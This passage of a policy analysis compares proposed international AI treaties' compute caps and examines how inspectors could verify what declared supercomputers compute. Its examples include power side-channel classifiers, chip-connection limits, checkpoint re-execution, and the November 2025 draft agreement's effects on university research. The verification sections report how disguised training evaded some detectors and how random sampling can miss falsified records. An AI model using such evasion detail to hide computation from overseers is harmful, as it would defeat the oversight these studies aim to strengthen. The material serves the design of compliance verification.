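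Unlike the caps, metered chips would let a regulator limit a laboratory's total computing, much as the chemical ceiling limits a state's total stock. The regulator could give a university an annual allowance and refuse to renew it if the accounts looked wrong. Aguirre discusses metering as a way to control models, not as a scheme for universities, so this would adapt his idea.

### Audits without a fixed ban, and limits built into chips

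In a March 2025 review of treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above its compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance rather than face an automatic ban. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

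This arrangement would restrict research fairly little. Small projects would stay outside the audits, and a large academic project could continue if it passed them, which no fixed cap would allow. But auditors would have to recognise a dangerous capability in time. Hausenloy and colleagues had already rejected auditing after development as insufficient, because an advanced system might improve quickly during training. Audits that begin during training would partly address this problem, but only if the auditors' tests are good enough. The treaty depends on those tests much more than a cap does.

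Three months later Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors published *Building the Pause Button*, which focuses on access to hardware. It proposes modifying chips to enforce limits on computation and on how well chips can be connected, tracing chips and their users, and restricting supply through export controls and production quotas. On-site inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections would check how people use the chips. In their comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten give the paper's cap as 10^25 FLOP and list no lower band, no separate threshold for academic users and no measures for finding hidden facilities.

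Under a cap of 10^25 with no lower threshold, a university project of up to about $50 million would need no approval for its size, but the hardware limits could still hurt universities. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so slowing the connections between chips is an effective way to limit it. Large scientific simulations, such as those of the climate, also need fast connections. A physics department that never trains a model could end up with slower machines unless it could obtain unrestricted chips, and then somebody would have to decide which departments qualify.

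### The caps compared

The table covers all six proposals and the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Building the Pause Button* come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which omits the other three proposals. Their entry for Scher and colleagues matches the text of that draft.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Limits on cluster speed |
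|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | 10^24 FLOP, except in the consortium | Lower threshold without a figure | None |
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 and 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
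| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | No fixed cap; auditors may order a pause | Compute threshold | None listed |
| *Building the Pause Button*, June 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents |

The numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the proposals count computation differently. Aguirre includes the computation behind every earlier model, so some projects would reach his cap of 10^27 sooner than the same cap in *A Narrow Path*. The draft treaty of 2023 defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train with shorter numbers, and the draft has no rule for converting them. The choice of conversion might change a total by a factor of two or four, which is small next to a thousandfold gap. Including earlier models, as Aguirre does, can change a total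 by far more.

### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

A cap that is too high could let somebody build AGI outside the controls, and one that is too low would hold up safe research. (*Taking control* appears to reverse these two effects.) Where drafters set the cap depends partly on how close they think existing models are to being dangerous.

In 2023, Miotti chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because he thought AGI was close. He cited GPT-4's high scores in professional exams and a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which implied that computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. He also cited forecasts from heads of AI companies, including an estimate by Shane Legg of Google DeepMind that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He described the cap as around the size of ChatGPT and added that the vast majority of AI development needs much less compute.

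These reasons to worry about large models support a cap near the size of models that existed in 2023, but they do not favor 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Companies have since trained models with far more computation and no extinction has followed, which suggests that a single run slightly above 10^24 was not as dangerous as the cap implied. This is weaker evidence against the cap than it may seem, because a drafter may set the number well below the level expected to be dangerous to leave a margin for improved algorithms, and nobody can retroactively lower a cap for a model already in circulation.

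How large that margin should be depends on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it fell by a factor of three each year, work that required 10^27 FLOP at the start would require 10^24 a little over six years later. Two drafters who agree about which capabilities are dangerous could still choose caps a thousandfold apart, because one expects governments to revise the cap every year and the other expects them to be slow. The draft treaty has both annual reviews and a low cap, so Miotti was apparently unwilling to rely on the reviews alone.

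The choice of cap also depends on a proposal's other rules. A cap of 10^27 would be very permissive on its own, but *A Narrow Path* combines it with licences from 10^25, a ceiling on cluster speed and conditions on what AI systems may do. Much of the restriction therefore comes from those rules, and the cap is a last barrier. This probably explains how Miotti could put his name to both 10^24 and 10^27 within two years, although he may also have wanted a plan that more governments would accept. The consortium proposal relies almost entirely on its cap. A low cap also sacrifices less under that proposal, because valuable work above the limit can continue in the exempt laboratory.

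A high compute cap with many conditions can restrict universities more than a low cap with few conditions. Hardly any department could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, but the 2023 draft treaty would regulate runs costing as little as $5,000. *A Narrow Path* has no such low threshold for new models and would leave nearly all academic training unregulated, but its licence requirement for modified models could apply to a researcher with a single chip.

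## Checking what a declared research facility computes

These caps depend on someone being able to tell what a registered machine has computed. Most proposals for doing so build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it works. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. A verifier picks a few short stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training for them and checks whether the results match. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

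Scher and Thiergart surveyed dozens of other methods, and Scher was later the lead author of the November 2025 draft. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combined the methods into six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two other groups studied the same problem. Wasil and co-authors (2024) relied on routine and challenge inspections at declared sites, without measuring what chips compute. Harack and co-authors (2025) added cameras, monitoring devices and cryptographic proofs of training.

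Most of this work assumes that the violator is a government. Scher and Thiergart consider one that is willing to spend billions of dollars and would readily accept a disguise that slows training by 20%. A university department is much less able to hide a violation, but the state that owns the university may be about as capable as the government they describe.

### Which sites need checking

Scher and Thiergart start with chips whose location the authorities already know, and try to exempt as many as possible from further monitoring. They first consider the type of chip, using the definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which depends on total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. This excludes most ordinary processors and most graphics chips sold for gaming. They then consider the number of AI chips at a site, since a site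 with only a few may be unable to complete a large run. Inspectors confirm the type and number on site, and continuous monitoring confirms that neither has changed.

The remaining sites must show that they are not part of a prohibited run. An operator can switch chips off, limit their connections so they cannot join a large run, or show that they were busy with permitted work. The operator then adds up the verified time. For example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 700,000 of these, at most 20,000 could have gone into hidden work. With H100s and the training speed assumed earlier, that is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, well under a cap of 10^24 but above a monitored threshold of 10^22.

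Scher and Thiergart doubt that the exclusions will last. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many small sites, and gaming chips might one day be pooled in the same way. They consider thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents without choosing one, and warn that even sites with a few hundred chips may be hard to exclude. The draft agreement, published a year later, set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

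They suggest that governments could offer tax incentives or cheap computing time to academic institutions that move their chips into large data centres. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but each site would host a wider mix of work.

### A climate job and its declaration

Suppose a climate group asks for 512 H100-equivalents for 24 hours on a national supercomputer that has 10,000. If used for AI training instead, that allocation could perform about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run of that size, but it would take 23 such allocations to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

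Part of the declaration already exists. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) explains that users of shared supercomputers must state in advance how many processors and how much memory they want, and for how long. A program called a scheduler then puts the jobs in a queue, which it can do without knowing what they compute. For verification, the operator would have to add the code, the input data and saved intermediate results, and link jobs that continue one another.

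A declaration proves nothing by itself. Its value is that it commits the operator to a specific account, which other checks can contradict.

A facility's account of its computing may be complicated even when everyone is honest. Scientific projects increasingly combine simulation, training and inference (running a finished model) at the same facility. A climate group might simulate storms, then use the output to train a small forecasting model later that day. Inspectors would have to distinguish the simulation from the training, and permitted training from part of a much larger training run.

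### Power measurements

A probe on a chip's power cable can record the current it draws without relying on the operator's software. Experiments in 2026 tested whether these recordings are enough to identify what the chip is computing.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and of 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, correctly labelled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even for models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Training can be distinguished mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks.

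The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69% in the cases they list. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule written for that disguise raised the figure to at least 98%, but this is weak evidence that the method would detect a disguise nobody has thought of yet.

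An error rate of 3% is also high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a monitor would mislabel about 500 of them per chip. Inspectors would need to ignore suspicious windows unless several occur close together.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a rule of this kind with a different type of detector, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed two years earlier. The detector is trained only on the declared work and flags everything else. In tests on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter model, where the declared work was inference and idling, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.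 The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip remains uncertain.

This approach suits a company that runs the same few models all day. On a scientific machine, where users keep bringing new code, it could be almost unusable. Undeclared non-AI work kept Kimpson's detector in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores did not separate that work from hidden training. The alarms were correct, since nobody had declared the work, but to avoid them inspectors would have to record each new program before researchers could use it freely. One short session may not be enough. With a reference made from about four minutes of one day's work, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would also have to supervise the recording, because when training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector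 missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no warning.

Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version whose training data included disguised workloads labelled every window of one ordinary kind of inference as training. The version built without that data failed to detect one form of hidden training at all. Error rates measured on one laboratory's programs may therefore be a poor guide to error rates on another's.

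The non-AI activity in both experiments consisted of idling and short synthetic programs, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, and neither experiment included a real scientific simulation. It is unknown how often a power monitor would misclassify a climate model as AI training.

Chips also have built-in sensors, which are cheaper to use. Gargiulo and Kulp report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these to achieve an average accuracy of 98% across twenty types of disguise, but only 43% on the hardest. But the operator's software reads the sensors and could report false values. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the simulated power draw of a whole site. They assumed one dominant workload over a background of smaller ones, which poorly describes a supercomputer running dozens of medium-sized jobs.

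A more basic difficulty is that such detectors detect training, which researchers on a declared machine are allowed to do as long as they stay below the cap. A chip goes through much the same steps whether it is one of eight training a small model or one of 8,000 training a large one. Neither single-chip experiment tested whether these cases can be told apart. To measure the size of a run, inspectors need to know which chips are working together and for how long.

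### Network traffic and numerical precision

Network measurements could supply some of this information. Baker and colleagues propose taps that would copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer could compare it with the declaration. The comparison could reveal a great deal, but engineers have yet to develop the taps or the analysis.

Measuring only the amount of traffic is easier but less informative. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) reports that climate simulations and large AI models both depend on heavy communication. Constant traffic among the climate group's 512 chips would therefore be consistent with either.

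Scher and Thiergart prefer limiting network traffic to interpreting it. Their example divides a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry text to and from a finished model but not the much larger volumes of data that pods must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

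This solution is attractive for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but the climate job would span four pods and run very slowly. The pods are also large by the standards of the stricter drafts. Under the assumptions used earlier, a pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months on its own, so inspectors would still need to check what each pod computes.

Traditional simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Proof that a chip had spent the whole day on 64-bit arithmetic would be good evidence against large-scale training, because training that way would waste most of the chip's speed. Proof of 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic would not be good evidence of large-scale training, because small-model training and inference use it too.

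Scher and Thiergart mention numerical precision only as one of several signals that might help, and they expect a determined government to be able to fake such signals. None of the 2026 experiments tested precision separately. Hardware may offer a simpler option. Some chips designed for inference have little capacity for 64-bit work, and a research centre could instead buy machines that are good at simulation and poor at AI. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest running non-AI work on ordinary processors. Using such hardware would remove much of the problem for inspectors, but it would not help the climate group with its forecasting model.

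### Rerunning part of the job

Baker and colleagues extend Shavit's idea from AI training to other computing. For a physics simulation, a verifier would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the program from the earlier one and check whether it reaches the later one. For a program that screens thousands of possible drugs, the verifier would repeat the analysis for a random sample of them.

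If the climate job saves its state every hour, a verifier could choose one of 24 one-hour segments to rerun. A cluster of 32 chips would need about 16 hours to repeat an hour's work by 512 chips, provided the simulation fits in its memory. The results may not match exactly, because the output of some programs depends on the hardware and on small random variations in its behavior. Climate models are chaotic, so tiny differences can grow. The verifier would need a tolerance wide enough to accept honest variation but narrow enough to reject a false record.

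The number of checks depends on how much of the record is false. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the stretches are false, 30 random checks will find at least one of them 96% of the time. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 0.3% of a year on the 10,000-chip machine. If the operator falsified the records for exactly that time, 30 checks would find a false stretch less than 10% of the time, and it would take more than 900 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that use few resources and cover every stretch, since random sampling can easily miss a few false ones.

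A matching result is strong evidence but not proof, because code can produce the expected answer without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues list countermeasures, such as analysing the code and checking that a model's performance improves at a plausible rate, but accept that someone may find a way around them. Researchers have run limited experiments on AI training records, but Baker and colleagues report none on simulations.

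Even after a perfect match, inspectors don't know what else the machine did. To find out, they must compare all verified work with everything the chips could have done, and the margin of error matters a lot. A chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the program. Some training methods also repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25.

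Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. At the speeds assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the cap in the strictest drafts. Methods that can catch a violation of that size could easily miss one just above 10^24 FLOP.

More frequent accounting would help. The same run would take up 17% of the 10,000-chip machine's week, so weekly accounts could reveal it even if they had a fairly large error. They would be less useful against a run spread over many months.

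### Inspectors and confidential research

Inspectors could answer many of these questions by reading the code. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that giving inspectors access can often replace verification technology, and code review needs no new instruments. The climate group could show its program, input files and the day's results to someone who knows the field. That person would still need to confirm that the chips were running the same code, which would require being on site when the job ran or having reliable records of it. Inspectors could also interview staff in private. Arms control inspectors have long used visits, cameras and interviews, but governments have not yet used these methods to check AI training under a treaty.

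AI companies would resist such access because their code and models are valuable. Some research is equally sensitive because it involves patient records, unpublished results or military work. Much research is not, however, and Baker and colleagues suggest that operators show inspectors any non-AI work that does not need protection. A climate group that plans to publish its code would lose little by showing it to inspectors. Universities might therefore be easier to inspect than companies, at least for their open research.

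The usual proposal for confidential work is to rerun samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take years of collaboration, because each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. A hospital might also be unable to send patient records there, or to keep them for as long as inspectors wanted.

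Signatures could avoid part of this problem. Scher and Thiergart expect the signals from a chip to depend much more on the program than on the data's content. If so, a medical group could run its program on invented patient records while inspectors read the code and record the chip's signals as a signature. Later, the inspectors would only need to check that the signals still matched. Kimpson's results make this look possible for a few stable programs, but nobody has tried it with medical software.

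The probes could expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' parameters and even users' text. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors examine the recordings on site under the operator's supervision, a practice they take from the IAEA.

### How ready the methods are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. The table compares some of their estimates with the evidence available by late 2026.

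| Method | Feasibility and time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | High, under 1 year | Precedents in arms control |
| Records of training runs | High, under 1 year | Schedulers hold part of the information |
| Signatures of declared work | High, under 2 years | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Slow connections between pods | High, under 2 years | Calculations only |
| Rerunning declared work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Limited experiments on AI training |
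| Secure processors that monitor or restrict chips | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Early designs |

Progress has been slower than estimated. Signatures were expected to be ready by November 2026 if work started at once, but Kimpson's test, published that month, covered a single chip. The methods that are ready now mostly establish that chips are present or switched off, so checking the climate job depends on the declaration and an inspector who reads the code.

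Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities, where they expect that authorities could prevent violations even if the technical methods fall short, because authorities can always cut the power. This is probably true, but cutting the power protects the cap by stopping the research. With the instruments available in 2026, a strict inspector could quite often apply the shutdown rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues to a large shared machine, unless its users were willing to open their code.

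## The draft agreement of November 2025: chip registers, inspectors and approved training

The shutdown rule is in Article VII of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An Executive Council would set policy by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections, receive the registers of chips and decide which research to restrict. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. A university would answer to its own government, which would have to enforce the rules at home, but for larger training runs the university would also need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors.

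### What a laboratory may train

Article IV allows training up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, requires approval from there to 10^24, and bans anything larger. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, is banned above 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. At the 2024 rental price used earlier, a run at the approval threshold costs about $50,000, and one at the post-training limit costs about $500,000.

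The draft limits post-training because some models are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them but could stop people from changing them on a large scale. Under the draft, a university could keep and run such a model and study how it works, which a strict reading of Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would forbid. This is probably the draft's most valuable permission for academics who examine finished models.

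The cap of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, with a margin for better algorithms. They consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless so far, and a hobbyist would not reach that total by accident. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, see what a given amount of computation now achieves, and adjust the thresholds, so officials would learn about progress in AI partly from academic projects.

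### Why the line is at 16 chips

The draft calls clusters above 16 H100-equivalents covered clusters. Scher and colleagues set the line there because training on 16 chips is slow, few individuals own that many AI chips, and a lower line would be harder to enforce. Three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) put the line at eight in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and the commentary on the draft acknowledges that the technical body might have to lower it to eight.

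Universities are much closer to this line than hobbyists are. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the agreement published in May 2026, describes 16 H100-equivalents in a footnote as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The definition also covers chips that are merely in the same place. One example is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. The example doesn't mention who owns them, so three research groups with one server each might jointly have a covered cluster. A set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, also counts.

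Newer chips make the threshold stricter in practice. NVIDIA's B200, the generation after the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a single server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents. A laboratory that replaces two old servers with one new one could move from exempt to covered despite owning fewer machines.

### The register

Each government has 120 days from the agreement's start to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The government must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may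 salvage or resell parts without permission. A computing centre would presumably have to treat returning a faulty card to the manufacturer as a transfer.

For most university groups with a covered cluster, registration would also mean moving the machine. Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into a manageable number of larger, monitored sites. The group would still own its chips and use them remotely, and the government might offer cheap electricity or buy the chips outright. The notes to an earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe this as no great burden because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for people who only train models, but researchers who study the hardware itself, such as its cooling or network, need physical access to it.

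The draft gives inconsistent timelines for registering clusters. Article V allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but under an appendix, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. Many university laboratories would be in the last group and could miss the 120-day deadline through no fault of their own.

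Under Article V, governments are also to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, because mixed sites are harder to verify. University computing centres commonly mix the two. However, according to the commentary, separating them is not strictly necessary and may be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

### Inspectors and written approval

Continuous verification under Article VII applies to everything a declared cluster computes, including work that involves no AI. The technical body chooses the methods and can limit the chips' speed, connections or numerical precision to make checking easier. It can also vary its checks by site. Military and intelligence centres might have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, while sites that once trained frontier models might need closer monitoring. A university with few secrets would have little basis for asking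 inspectors to stay out. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if members thought it unfair.

A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires a further procedure:

1. The government reports the run to the technical body before it starts, with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision, at the site or through a secure system. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access.
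3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if its capabilities or behaviour look worrying. The researchers may make only small changes that the technical body approved in advance.
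5. The technical body can obtain the finished model and test it.

The draft sets no deadline for a decision and does not limit an inspector's grounds for refusal. The researchers' government could dispute a refusal under Article XI, but the Executive Council would hear the dispute, and the council's only initial members are the two countries that sent the inspectors.

Medical projects might also be unable to give inspectors enough access, which is a reason to refuse the run. The commentary names health records among the data that need protection, and the draft requires access logs and bars inspectors from taking data away, but a hospital might still be unable to show patient records to foreign officials, even under supervision.

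The technical body maintains an "AI Technique Whitelist" of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues expect checks against this list to expose illegal research, because a new method in an approved run would be evidence that somebody had developed it. The list would also restrict ordinary research on training methods. Computer scientists usually try a method on small models and then on progressively larger ones, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Under the draft, they would have to stop at 10^22 FLOP unless the technical body added the method to its list.

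### Carve-outs

The carve-outs in Article IV(4) allow supervised runs above the cap. They can also create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Medical technology is one of the named activities. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can add others, but any council member can veto an addition.

A group that works on medical scans has a named ground for an exception, but a climate or linguistics group has to persuade the Director-General, and the draft gives no criteria or timetable for the decision. The draft is also unclear about adapting a large existing model to medicine, which is the type of project a medical school is most likely to propose. The provision for exceptions allows carve-outs above the general cap but does not mention the separate limit on post-training.

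### Challenge inspections

A member that suspects a site can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection under Article X. If the council agrees, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime others may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the requesting country must both accept the team's members. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

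Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues name as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In the AI draft, the two powers are also supposed to rely on their own intelligence services, and the technical body must give them everything it learns. This may be enough for them to trust each other. But a third country that suspected a Chinese or American research centre would have no comparable right to information and could not override a veto.

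For a declared university machine, challenge inspections matter less than the inspectors already on site. Challenge inspections would be more useful for checking a laboratory that claims to have fewer than 16 chips.

### Research restricted at any size

A laboratory can respect every limit on chips and training and still break Article VIII. This article restricts four kinds of work, however little computing they need:

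- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- decentralised training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

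The last two would affect physics and engineering departments that never train a model.

Applied research in fields such as medicine and climate science remains free provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, but researchers could break this condition by accident. Suppose a chemistry group designs a neural network to predict which crystals are stable. Article VIII encourages this. If the group then notices that its design also makes language models much cheaper to train, it has probably made a restricted discovery. Article IX requires each government to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries, so the group might have to withhold a method it developed for chemistry.

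The technical body sorts restricted research into controlled research, which researchers may do if they let officials monitor and review it, and prohibited research, which nobody may do. The draft does not specify which topics belong in which class. A division staffed by representatives of all member countries would decide, and researchers could ask it to clarify or move a boundary. The prohibition is very broad for a university, because it covers teaching, supervising, funding and publishing prohibited work as well as doing it.

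The boundary is also unclear for research that involves no training. Article VIII refers mainly to training methods, and a definition elsewhere in the draft excludes prompting (finding better instructions for a finished model). But the commentary lists advances in inference among the progress the ban should cover. Academic groups do a lot of this work because it is cheap, and they could not tell from the draft whether it would remain legal.

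The draft's restrictions could also affect safety research. Scher and colleagues hope that researchers will use the pause to work out how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and they suggest a strong record in this field as one condition for lifting the restrictions. The draft does not restrict studies of how existing models work, but a training method that made models follow instructions more reliably might also make them more capable, so the group that invented it would need a ruling.

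Each government would create or appoint an agency to explain these rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries, possibly with someone from the home government present. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Scher and colleagues think tracking the main researchers is feasible because there are few of them, roughly 5,000 at the leading companies and about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences. They suggest governments could begin with restrictions on publication and funding, which would affect universities early because they depend on both.

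### Four jobs on one supercomputer

A university supercomputer with 10,000 H100-equivalents is large enough that inspectors could probably install their equipment on site instead of moving the chips. The times below use the same speeds as the earlier table of training times.

| Job | Time on the whole machine | Permission to train | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate simulation | Depends on the model | None needed | Operator must be able to show what the chips did |
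| Training with 10^21 FLOP | Under 2 minutes | None needed | Method must not be restricted research |
| Training with 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 hours | American and Chinese inspectors | Approved techniques only |
| Training with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 days | Banned without a carve-out | Technical body supervises any exception |

The climate simulation doesn't adjust the parameters of an AI model, so Article IV does not apply. The job still has to pass continuous verification, and the shutdown rule could stop it even though Article VIII encourages climate modelling.

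The 10^21 run might train a model to identify birds from recordings. The biologists need no approval for it and can use any technique that is not restricted research. On the supercomputer, however, inspectors would want to know that it was not part of a larger run. Sixteen chips in a laboratory without inspectors would finish the same job in less than 18 hours. Researchers would therefore have a good reason to run small jobs on small machines, which would leave the large shared machine with the work that is hardest to check.

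Researchers who want a language model specialised in chemistry might need the 10^23 FLOP run. It would have to go through all five steps of the approval procedure, and the wait could easily be longer than the training. A mistake would also take a long time to fix, since the researchers would need consent for any correction beyond the small changes already agreed. A medical version might benefit from a carve-out that makes approval the normal outcome. If the researchers want to continue training an existing model instead, the draft allows runs of at most 10^23 FLOP.

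The fourth job is roughly as large as the training run behind gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025. The university would need a carve-out before it started. If the government discovered the run under way without a carve-out, it would have to stop the run and report it to the technical body. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. That presumption would apply even to a university that had only underestimated the size of its run.

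### Apertus and the cap

Public institutions have already trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public research supercomputer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, so the example above is realistic. They trained the larger of its two versions, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

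A common rule of thumb estimates the computation from these two numbers. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

training total ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the larger version, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the cap. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of about six for this version to fall under the cap, and the rule is usually much more accurate than that for models of this type. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, comes to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would be legal with approval if its developers used only techniques on the list.

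The agreement would not make the Swiss teams delete the larger model, but they could not train a successor of the same size without an exemption. Under the cap, a new model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens could have only about 11 billion parameters. The teams would have more freedom to adapt the existing model. By the same formula, they could train all 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion more tokens without approval (10^22 FLOP), or on about 240 billion with approval (10^23 FLOP). The lower limit would probably cover most academic projects that adapt a model to a particular subject or language.

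National programmes can afford to reach these caps, although individual university departments cannot. The draft would end public projects on the scale of Apertus. These projects tend to publish their data and methods, which makes their models useful to other scientists but also lets anyone copy them.

### From September 2025 to May 2026

The annotated draft on the If Anyone Builds It website dates from September 2025. It has the same 16-chip threshold, register deadlines and training thresholds as the November draft. The table shows the differences that matter most for research.

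| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 countries, mostly majority votes | The United States and China at first, consensus |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond in 30 days, though it can extend the time | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Techniques in those runs | No approved list | Approved list only |
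| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body decides, each council member has a veto |
| Challenge inspections | Majority vote of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Restricted AI methods | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods | Significant advances towards superintelligence |
| Monitoring of some researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

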